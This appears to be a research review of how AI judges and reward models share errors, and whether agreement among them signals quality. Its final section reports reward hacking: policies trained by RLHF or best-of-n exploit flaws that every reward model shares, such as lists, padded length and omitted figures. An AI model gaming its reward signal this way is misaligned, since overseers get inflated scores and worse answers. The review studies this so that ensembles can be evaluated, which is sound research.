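Goel and colleagues devised a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It extends error consistency by treating different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option, as well as its top choice. Write p₁(o) and p₂(o) for the probabilities that two models give to option o, and m₁ and m₂ for the average probabilities they give to the correct option. Then

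observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The observed term is the chance that the two models would choose the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. The expected term is the same chance for two independent models that spread their wrong guesses evenly. If two models each assign the correct option a probability of 70% on average, and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

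Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them on a multiple-choice version of the test. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and after adjusting for the models' real accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

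They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. If this trend holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Part of the trend may come from the formula. CAPA's expected-agreement term assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but strong models probably fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong option.

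### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured how shared errors affect a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

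All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. On 29 of the 51 pairs, the judges also chose the same wrong label, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. A developer who assumed independence would have expected about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

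On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the same nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

More complex ways of combining the judges' votes barely helped. On the sentence pairs, a simple majority was right 72.0% of the time, the Dawid-Skene model 70.7%, and a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy 72.2%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap between a simple majority and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between the judges closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and cut the effective number of votes to 1.94.

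Mixing judges from different families also helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similarly small family effect among 15 models that answered exam questions. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on an easier set of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. The family effect may be larger for preferences, since the gap among Kohli's judges was 0.11 on RewardBench.

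How differently two models write may be a better guide to whether they share mistakes than who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this by compressing 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, because a compression program shrinks two texts further when it can reuse patterns from one in the other. They removed the effects of length and character frequencies. On all ten exam benchmarks they tried, models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. Panels of five models picked for dissimilar writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels.

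### Judges of two designs

Models with different designs might also make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two kinds of judge that grade answers against written criteria. Three were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted grade instead of writing text. In that respect they resemble reward models.

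The comparison used seven collections of essays, dialogues and other answers that people had graded on a scale. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each collection and checked how the three language models had graded the same answers. In 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), the language model gave the same wrong grade as Jev. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other answers with the same human grade on the same criterion. For the Decider's confident errors, the actual rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

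The expected rates are high because most of these judges graded more harshly than people. On essays by learners of English, human raters put 36% of cases in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the shared errors reflect incomplete instructions as much as a flaw in the judges. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other.

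The two designs may be less separate than they look. Perplexity's released code for training the Decider uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to the OpenAI judge in the comparison. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

### How often everyone is wrong

A developer who relies on unanimity needs to know how often all the models are wrong together, and pairwise correlations do not determine this. If five models each err on 30% of items, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3, all five are wrong on 9.2% of items in the shared-cue example.

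A beta-binomial model fits the same error rate and correlation but gives a different answer. It assumes that each item has its own error probability, that these probabilities follow a smooth (beta) distribution across items, and that the models err independently on any given item. The table shows how each error changes the odds of the next.

| Chance of an error | Shared cue | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
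| First model | 30% | 30% |
| Second, if the first is wrong | 51% | 51% |
| Third, if the first two are wrong | 71% | 62% |
| Fourth, if the first three are wrong | 88% | 69% |
| Fifth, if the first four are wrong | 96% | 74% |
| All five | 9.2% | 4.9% |

The two columns are identical for panels of two models and differ for panels of three or more. With nine models, all nine are wrong on 9.0% of items under the shared cue and 2.1% under the beta-binomial model. If the models' errors were independent, all of them would be wrong on 0.24% of items in a panel of five and about 0.002% in a panel of nine.

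Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more models. To see which pattern real models follow, Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set.

Chen compared this with a prediction from a Gaussian copula, a method that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) had applied to language models. The copula gives each model a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem, correlated with the other models' scores, and the model errs when its score falls below its threshold. When fitted to the errors of every pair, the copula predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. A simpler version with one common factor did not underestimate how often pairs fail together, but as the pool grew to 67 models,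 the observed rate rose to about 2.5 times its prediction (uncertainty range 1.7 to 3.4).

Chen's explanation is a "common shock", which works like the shared cue. On some fraction of items, something causes every model to fail at once. Adding more models cannot reduce the rate at which they all fail below that fraction.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. Chen gave the same models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without options, every model failed the same 10 questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, some model will usually pick the right answer by luck. Without options, models can give different wrong answers, so they did not necessarily agree on the 10 they all failed. Comparing two answers is worse than either format for a panel of reward models, because if they are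 all wrong, they have all chosen the same answer. And if they follow the same cue, they aren't guessing, so none of them will be right by luck.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an extreme case of shared error among 14 language models that checked the output of other language models. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, and only 2% were caught by all 14. All 14 recognised about 58% of the valid outputs. A shared tendency to approve outputs would produce both results.

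### Are some questions simply hard?

Models could fail on the same items without sharing any bias if those items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli measured each sentence pair's difficulty from its 100 human labels, assuming that people disagree more about harder pairs. Kohli then sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty and simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates at each level but were otherwise independent. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with ten levels.

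A second test shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, which preserves only the correlation due to difficulty. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

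But a question that is easy for people may be hard for language models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made a stronger version of the objection by estimating difficulty from the models' own answers. (Garg is also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams:

P(model j gets item i right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

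Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the item's easiness, aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jo and colleagues applied this formula to leaderboard data like that of Kim and colleagues. When they let easiness vary between items, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

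The same researchers then showed that this result is not conclusive. The excess correlation also vanished when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, because the method classed any question those models all got wrong as hard. The correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. They also proved that enough hidden variables can make any pattern of shared errors look independent.

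Whether an item is "hard" or the models "share an error" is partly a choice of words. Either way, developers need to recognise in advance the items that models unanimously get wrong. Kohli's results suggest that human disagreement identifies only some of them.

### Are the labels wrong?

A wrong answer key also makes good models look as if they share a mistake. In Chen's study, the copula predicted about 8 problems that all 67 models would get wrong, but there were 17. Nine or ten wrong keys among the 330 problems could account for the excess.

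Forecasting questions avoid disputed labels because events settle the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. However, even three ideal forecasters with the same information would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would give the same probabilities and miss in the same direction when an event was surprising. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

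Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels by finding items where strong models tended to disagree with the label. They collected the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models almost always match the label and another in which they almost never do. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. According to their reference labels, 81% of the 874 flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

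About 3% of RewardBench items were flagged as mislabeled. Kohli's panel disagreed with the labels on 7.3% of the RewardBench items it judged, so bad labels probably explain less than half of its apparent errors there.

The 81% is less reliable than it looks because the reference labels came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a bias, GPT-5.4 may share it. This matters most in the hardest chat section of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the method flagged 32% of items. Those items pair a deliberately short correct answer with a detailed answer that contains a planted mistake. When strong models prefer the detailed answer, the benchmark's label may penalize a helpful reply too heavily for a small flaw, or the models may be overrating length. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method cannot rule out biases shared across the panel.

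When nearly all models choose the same wrong option out of many, that is stronger evidence against the label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. All 37 models got 160 of the questions wrong. On seven questions, 36 or 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven questions had either a wrong answer key or more than one right answer. Disagreement with a label is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that three models that read both images and text unanimously rejected the label on 8.9% of a benchmark's questions. It treats these labels only as candidates for correction, because when two of the models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% after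 the researchers shuffled answers between questions.

For trained reward models, the best evidence suggests the opposite. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 RewardBench items from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and asked doctoral students who specialise in language technology to judge them afresh, with three students judging each item. The students' majority agreed with the original label on 98% of the items, so the reward models were wrong, and the labels right, in nearly all of these cases. Samples of seven and 50 items can't show how often each outcome occurs in general, but the difference between them is plausible. Land and Bikel found that reward models do relatively worse on factual questions than on preference comparisons, so when reward models jointly reject a label, they may have missed something a careful reader would catch.

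## Where has agreement proved a useful sign of quality?

Shared errors weaken agreement as evidence of quality, but it still has some value. In Kohli's test, for example, the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong far less often than their split ones. Developers of reward models also treat agreement as a sign of correctness when they clean preference data. They keep the pairs whose labels a reward model agrees with and discard the rest, or even swap their labels.

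### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how Skywork turned 40 million public preference pairs into a training set. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, annotators checked labels under a strict protocol that included looking up facts and running code. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. A reward model learned from these labels, and its mistakes on the human-checked pairs determined which pairs the language models labelled next. After eight rounds, Skywork had a "best" reward model from this process and a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

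The second stage was automated. If the best model agreed with a pair's original label, however narrowly, the pair stayed as it was. If not, the decision went to the language models, guided again by human-checked examples. A further check kept a pair only if the gold model and either the best model or the language models agreed with its label. Skywork kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. As an experiment, it also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels swapped.

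A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding swapped pairs raised the smaller model's average to 88.6%.

Liu and colleagues tested how much of this came from the filtering by training reward models on differently filtered versions of an earlier, smaller pool. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores before and after the eight rounds of the first stage.

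| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs that models approved, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with swapped labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Pairs approved with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with swapped labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering by models alone gained 2 points over the unfiltered data, and filtering with human guidance gained almost 7. Swapping the labels of rejected pairs added another 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, probably because the unguided models had rejected many good labels along with the bad ones.

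A second test supports that explanation. Liu and colleagues had people judge samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or swap.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama-based model | 69% | 57% |
| Older Gemma-based model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
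| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Skywork built the two older models on different base models, but combining them worked no better than using the Gemma-based one alone. Combining the best and gold models helped, though most of the benefit came from the gold model. Some of the gold model's advantage may come from shared annotation rules, if the people in this test followed the same protocol as the annotators it learned from.

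### Two models that check each other

A reward model can also filter data while it is still being trained. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained two reward models side by side on the same preference data. In each batch, each model selected the 70–80% of pairs whose labels it rated most probable, and the other model trained on those.

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models that filtered training data for each other. On data with its original labels, this method reached an average accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 74.1% for the best of three other methods for noisy labels. When they swapped 40% of the labels in Anthropic's preference data at random, an ordinary reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench, a model that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, and the pair scored 74.4%. (They reported the better of the two models,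 chosen on separate data, which gives the method a small advantage.) A model that selects its own training data tends to keep the labels that fit its existing mistakes, so a second model helps if it makes different mistakes.

Random swaps are an easy case, though, because they are unrelated to the answers' content and leave no pattern for both models to learn. But if annotators slightly favour jargon, both models can learn that bias, and each will then accept the other's jargon-laden pairs.

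*RLTHF* (2025) swapped every human label that a single reward model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those in a collection of Reddit summaries. Policies trained on the swapped labels improved more than policies trained on the originals, so the swaps probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model also contradicted a sizeable share of labels in most categories of open preference data, and treats this as support for filtering, though a contradiction doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

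Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to do without human preference labels. They compared two verdicts from one language model on which of two answers was better. They got the first by prompting the model as a judge, and the second by measuring which answer its training had made more probable, relative to the model it started from. The two verdicts conflicted on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two verdicts must have been about as accurate as chance.

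Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to make its two verdicts agree, and used only the pairs on which they matched to improve its answers. Its win rate on a standard chatbot test, adjusted for length, improved by 14%, more than with the usual self-training method. The gain can't all be attributed to the agreement filter, because they also added a penalty for length. Training two verdicts to match also makes them agree more often whether or not they become more accurate.

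### When disagreement equals error

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two image classifiers trained in the same way, apart from random details, disagreed about as often as either was wrong. On pictures in ten categories, classifiers that learned from the same images with different starting weights were wrong 33.7% of the time and disagreed 30.7% of the time. Classifiers that learned from separate images were wrong 34.1% of the time and disagreed 35.4% of the time. The disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, was therefore a good estimate of the error rate.

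Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. For a choice between answers A and B, let q be the share of possible training runs that would pick A on a given item. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every value of q, A is the right answer on a fraction q of the items with that value.

Two runs disagree on such an item if one picks A and the other picks B:

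P(disagreement) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

A is right on a fraction q of these items, and there a run errs with probability 1 − q. B is right on the other 1 − q, and there a run errs with probability q:

P(error) = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The two rates match for every value of q, so they match overall. If 80% of runs pick A, for example, both rates are 32%.

Calibration is a strong assumption. When every run picks A, q is 1, so a calibrated ensemble is never unanimously wrong. The proof therefore excludes by assumption the errors that a developer who relies on unanimity has to worry about.

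The equality also implies that any two models share many of their errors. If each model errs at rate e and both err together at rate w, they disagree at rate 2(e − w). This equals e only if w is half of e, so when one model is wrong, the other makes the same mistake half the time. Two models that are each 90% accurate would then be wrong on 5.6% of the items they agree on, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

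Disagreement can also estimate the error rate accurately without calibration. In the shared-cue example, two models disagree on 29.4% of items and each is wrong on 30%, yet a unanimous panel of nine models would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Unfamiliar data and trained reward models

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested the calibration of an ensemble of 25 image classifiers. Calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, even on familiar images, and it was worse overall on a test set that included images from another source. Developers most need an estimate of the error rate on unfamiliar data, but they can't assume calibration there, and checking it requires labels. Kirsch and Gal point out that anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their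 paper after reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's note.

Still, disagreement predicted error better than the theory can explain. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration deteriorated. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For pretrained classifiers, disagreement roughly equaled error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

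All of this evidence concerns images. Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation reward models contradicted about 29% of human labels but disagreed with each other on 22% of pairs. Their disagreement rate would therefore have underestimated their error rate, although noisy labels make the comparison rough.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble of reward models for summaries, all built on one base model, disagreed more on the items they got wrong. They used a reward model trained on all the human data as a proxy for the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, though it rose modestly with larger ensembles and larger models.

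The same kind of ensemble was well calibrated on average, meaning its predicted probabilities roughly matched how often people chose each summary. A developer could therefore trust its predictions over many pairs, even though its disagreement about any single pair revealed little. Using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label did not help Gleave and Irving, but it had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on robot control and Atari games. Most earlier research on such ensembles trained the models from scratch, which avoids the similarity that comes from a shared base model.

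### Which verdicts are wrong?

Among judges, agreement does help to pick out the wrong verdicts, but other signals do it better. Ba and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges. One was vote entropy, which measures how evenly the votes split. If a share p of the judges choose answer A,

vote entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. A second signal applies the same formula to the average of the judges' probabilities, so a panel that votes for A with only 55% confidence counts as uncertain. Ba and colleagues' own score combines the uncertainty of the panel's preference with two other signals. One is high when a judge's confidence doesn't match the confidence predicted from the other judges' responses. The other, available on three of the benchmarks, estimates how much the verdict would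 change if the answers were swapped or the grading instructions changed.

The table shows how often the majority was wrong, first on all items and then on the half that each signal rated safest.

| Benchmark | All items | Vote entropy | Average probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot comparisons | 34.3% | 25.2% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| Spotting made-up facts | 19.4% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
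| Exam questions | 23.0% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 37.1% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| Mixed prompts (LLMEval²) | 21.0% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

Agreement more than halved the error rate on exam questions but barely reduced it on the mixed prompts, where the test sets had only 40 items. When a wrong verdict is paired with a right one, vote entropy gives the wrong one a higher risk score about 63% of the time, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with 67% for the average probability and 70% for the combined score.

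Vote entropy can't detect a unanimous error, because it is 0 whether the judges are all correct or all wrong. More generally, it can't separate items with the same split. To see whether other signals can, Ba and colleagues compared only items with identical votes. For example, they compared a four-to-one verdict only with others in which the same four judges had backed the same candidate. Vote entropy was then no better than chance, at 50%, while the judges' own confidence reached 62% and the combined score 69%. In one chatbot comparison, all 17 judges chose the answer that people had rejected. Vote entropy was therefore 0, but the estimated effect of swapping the two answers was at the top of the range.

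So hesitation or instability can reveal that a panel is wrong, but a confident, stable panel can be wrong without showing either sign. On LLMBar, when the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 80%, the combined score did little better than chance (54%). Swapping the order of the answers also can't test reward models that score each answer separately, although the gap between two scores could serve as a measure of confidence.

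### Panels of smaller judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for replacing one large judge with several small ones. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 and agreed more closely with human annotators on three sets of factual questions. The panel's Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4.

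GPT-4 was a weak baseline here. Telling it not to overthink raised its κ on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's best member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 on the three sets, almost the same as the full panel. The panel's lead over its best member was larger when the judges ranked chatbots. Kendall's τ with a public ranking was 0.78 for the panel, 0.73 for its best member and 0.67 for GPT-4.

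Kohli later found that the best of nine judges matched or beat the full panel in every condition tested. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Verga and colleagues. In their tests, Haiku was the best panel member on two sets of questions and Command R on the third, so the panel's main advantage was that developers didn't need to know in advance which judge to trust. A developer with enough human labels to identify the best judge gains much less from a panel.

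Pooling also reduced favouritism. On one set of questions, each model that served as a judge marked its own answers more generously, relative to human marks, than the other judges did. Since each judge favoured a different model, the others could outvote it.

### What the successes have in common

In most of these cases, the models agreed with something from outside the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues used reward models to approve or reject existing labels, many of which came from people. Verga and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer to each factual question. Skywork's filter depended on its human-verified labels. In a single-round test, a panel of strong language models without human examples improved the reward model by only 0.1 points.

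More careful human labeling also helped. When Skywork's annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their filtering improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2.

The evidence for mixing base models is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small Llama and a small Qwen that filtered for each other reached 78.8% on RewardBench, compared with 77.6% for two Llamas and 77.2% for two Qwens. With larger models, two Qwens (86.2%) did better than a Qwen and a Llama (85.1%). Combining Skywork's older Llama-based and Gemma-based models brought no gain. A different base model seems to help only if it makes different errors, and sometimes a stronger model helps more.

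These cases may also have familiar data in common. The equality Jiang and colleagues found between disagreement and test error was most reliable on images like those in training, and Skywork drew the preference pairs for both stages from the same broad range of public datasets. Skywork's reward models also scored existing answers, none of which came from a policy optimized to score well with them.

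## What happens to agreement when a language model is optimised against the reward models?

Best-of-n selection and RLHF change which answers the reward models score. Both methods favour answers that the models overrate, so agreement on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to agreement on the answers these methods favour.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that makes every reward model in an ensemble overrate it by 20 points, enough to outscore any answer without it, and that the models score the other 999 accurately. A developer who checks 100 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of never seeing the trick. Best-of-64 selection picks an answer with the trick on 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. RLHF can go further, because each high score makes the policy more likely to use the trick again. Eventually nearly every answer might contain it, and the reward models that passed the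 developer's check would almost always agree on a score that is too high.

If the trick worked on only one of the five models, the average score would be 4 points too high instead of 20, and an honest answer would beat it more often. Averaging shrinks errors that only one model makes, so a search for high-scoring answers will mostly find errors the models share.

### The first tests of ensembles

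Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and it would be expensive to have people judge them all. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the preference data used to train smaller reward models. As the researchers optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the gold model rose and then fell.

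*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this method to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. The five models in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

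They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, or about 75% with the swapped labels. The gold score never turned downwards under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean with the swapped labels.

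Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced final quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against their mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The low disagreement in the second case is hard to use as evidence that the models were right, because the policy was rewarded for keeping disagreement low. Gold scores were also better in that case, but the experiment's design favoured ensembles. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, and randomly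 swapped labels contain no pattern from which all five models could learn the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data later that year and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts. (For the third task, the models learned to check whether one text follows from another, not to predict preferences.)

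The 25 models performed almost identically on familiar data. Among the largest models for Reddit summaries, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one model selected the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. On average, the selecting model scored the summary 2.88, models that shared its pretraining scored it 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it 2.35. For a summary picked at random, all three averages were 0.67.

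Even the more sceptical models may have scored these summaries too highly. In an idealised case, answer quality has a variance of 1, and each model's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5. If all of these are normally distributed, the answer that one model scores highest out of 32 gets an average of 2.93 from that model and 2.20 from the others, while its true quality averages 1.46. Half of the first model's overstatement shows up as disagreement, but the rest is shared by all the models, so it can't be detected from the scores alone.

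Two reward models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 on 43% of posts, while two pretrained separately did so on 26%. The models that agreed less made the better ensemble. An ensemble of five models with different pretraining seeds had a 90% win rate against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for five that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single model.

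In RLHF the differences could be much larger. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against their smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty step by step. The table gives the assistant's scores from a much larger reward model, which they used to measure quality.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
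|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The values in all three columns fall at the end, which is overoptimisation. The fall came later and was smaller for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. With larger reward models, this kind of ensemble showed no such fall at the penalties tested.

Here too, the larger reward model may overstate how well the ensembles perform, because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

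### Failures that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' answers with the preference data and found several habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent.

After RLHF against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, and the share was about the same after training against any of three individual members. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones.

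The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Here, annotators had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying in the preference data, but the policy's summaries ended up far longer than the ones annotators had preferred.

The news summaries, by contrast, got shorter and left out numbers, which is a safe strategy for a policy rewarded for accuracy because it avoids errors in the figures. Ensembles brought little improvement on this task. The researchers suspect that all the reward models favoured the same simple trick.

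Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls that resemble their training data, but too little about examples far from it, such as these odd answers. They can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction.

### More disagreement, same verdict

Optimisation made the reward models disagree more, even though they all kept rewarding the same flaws. During RLHF on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post and had the reward models rank them. The rank correlation between models fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining.

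An invented example shows how both can happen. Five reward models learn from summaries of one to three sentences, where longer summaries are better. Each model learns a slightly different bonus per sentence: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. Actual quality stops improving after three sentences.

When the five reward models compare a two-sentence summary with a three-sentence one, they correctly favour the longer one by 0.8 to 1.2 points. When they compare a three-sentence summary with a 23-sentence one, they favour the longer one by 16 to 24 points. All five are wrong in the same direction in the second comparison, even though the spread between their margins is 20 times as wide.

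Cautious ways of combining the scores don't solve this. The minimum is still 16 points higher for the 23-sentence summary. The mean minus one standard deviation is 17 points higher, and keeps rising with every added sentence. The mean minus half the variance, a setting that worked well for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n selection, starts to fall only once the summary is 50 sentences too long.

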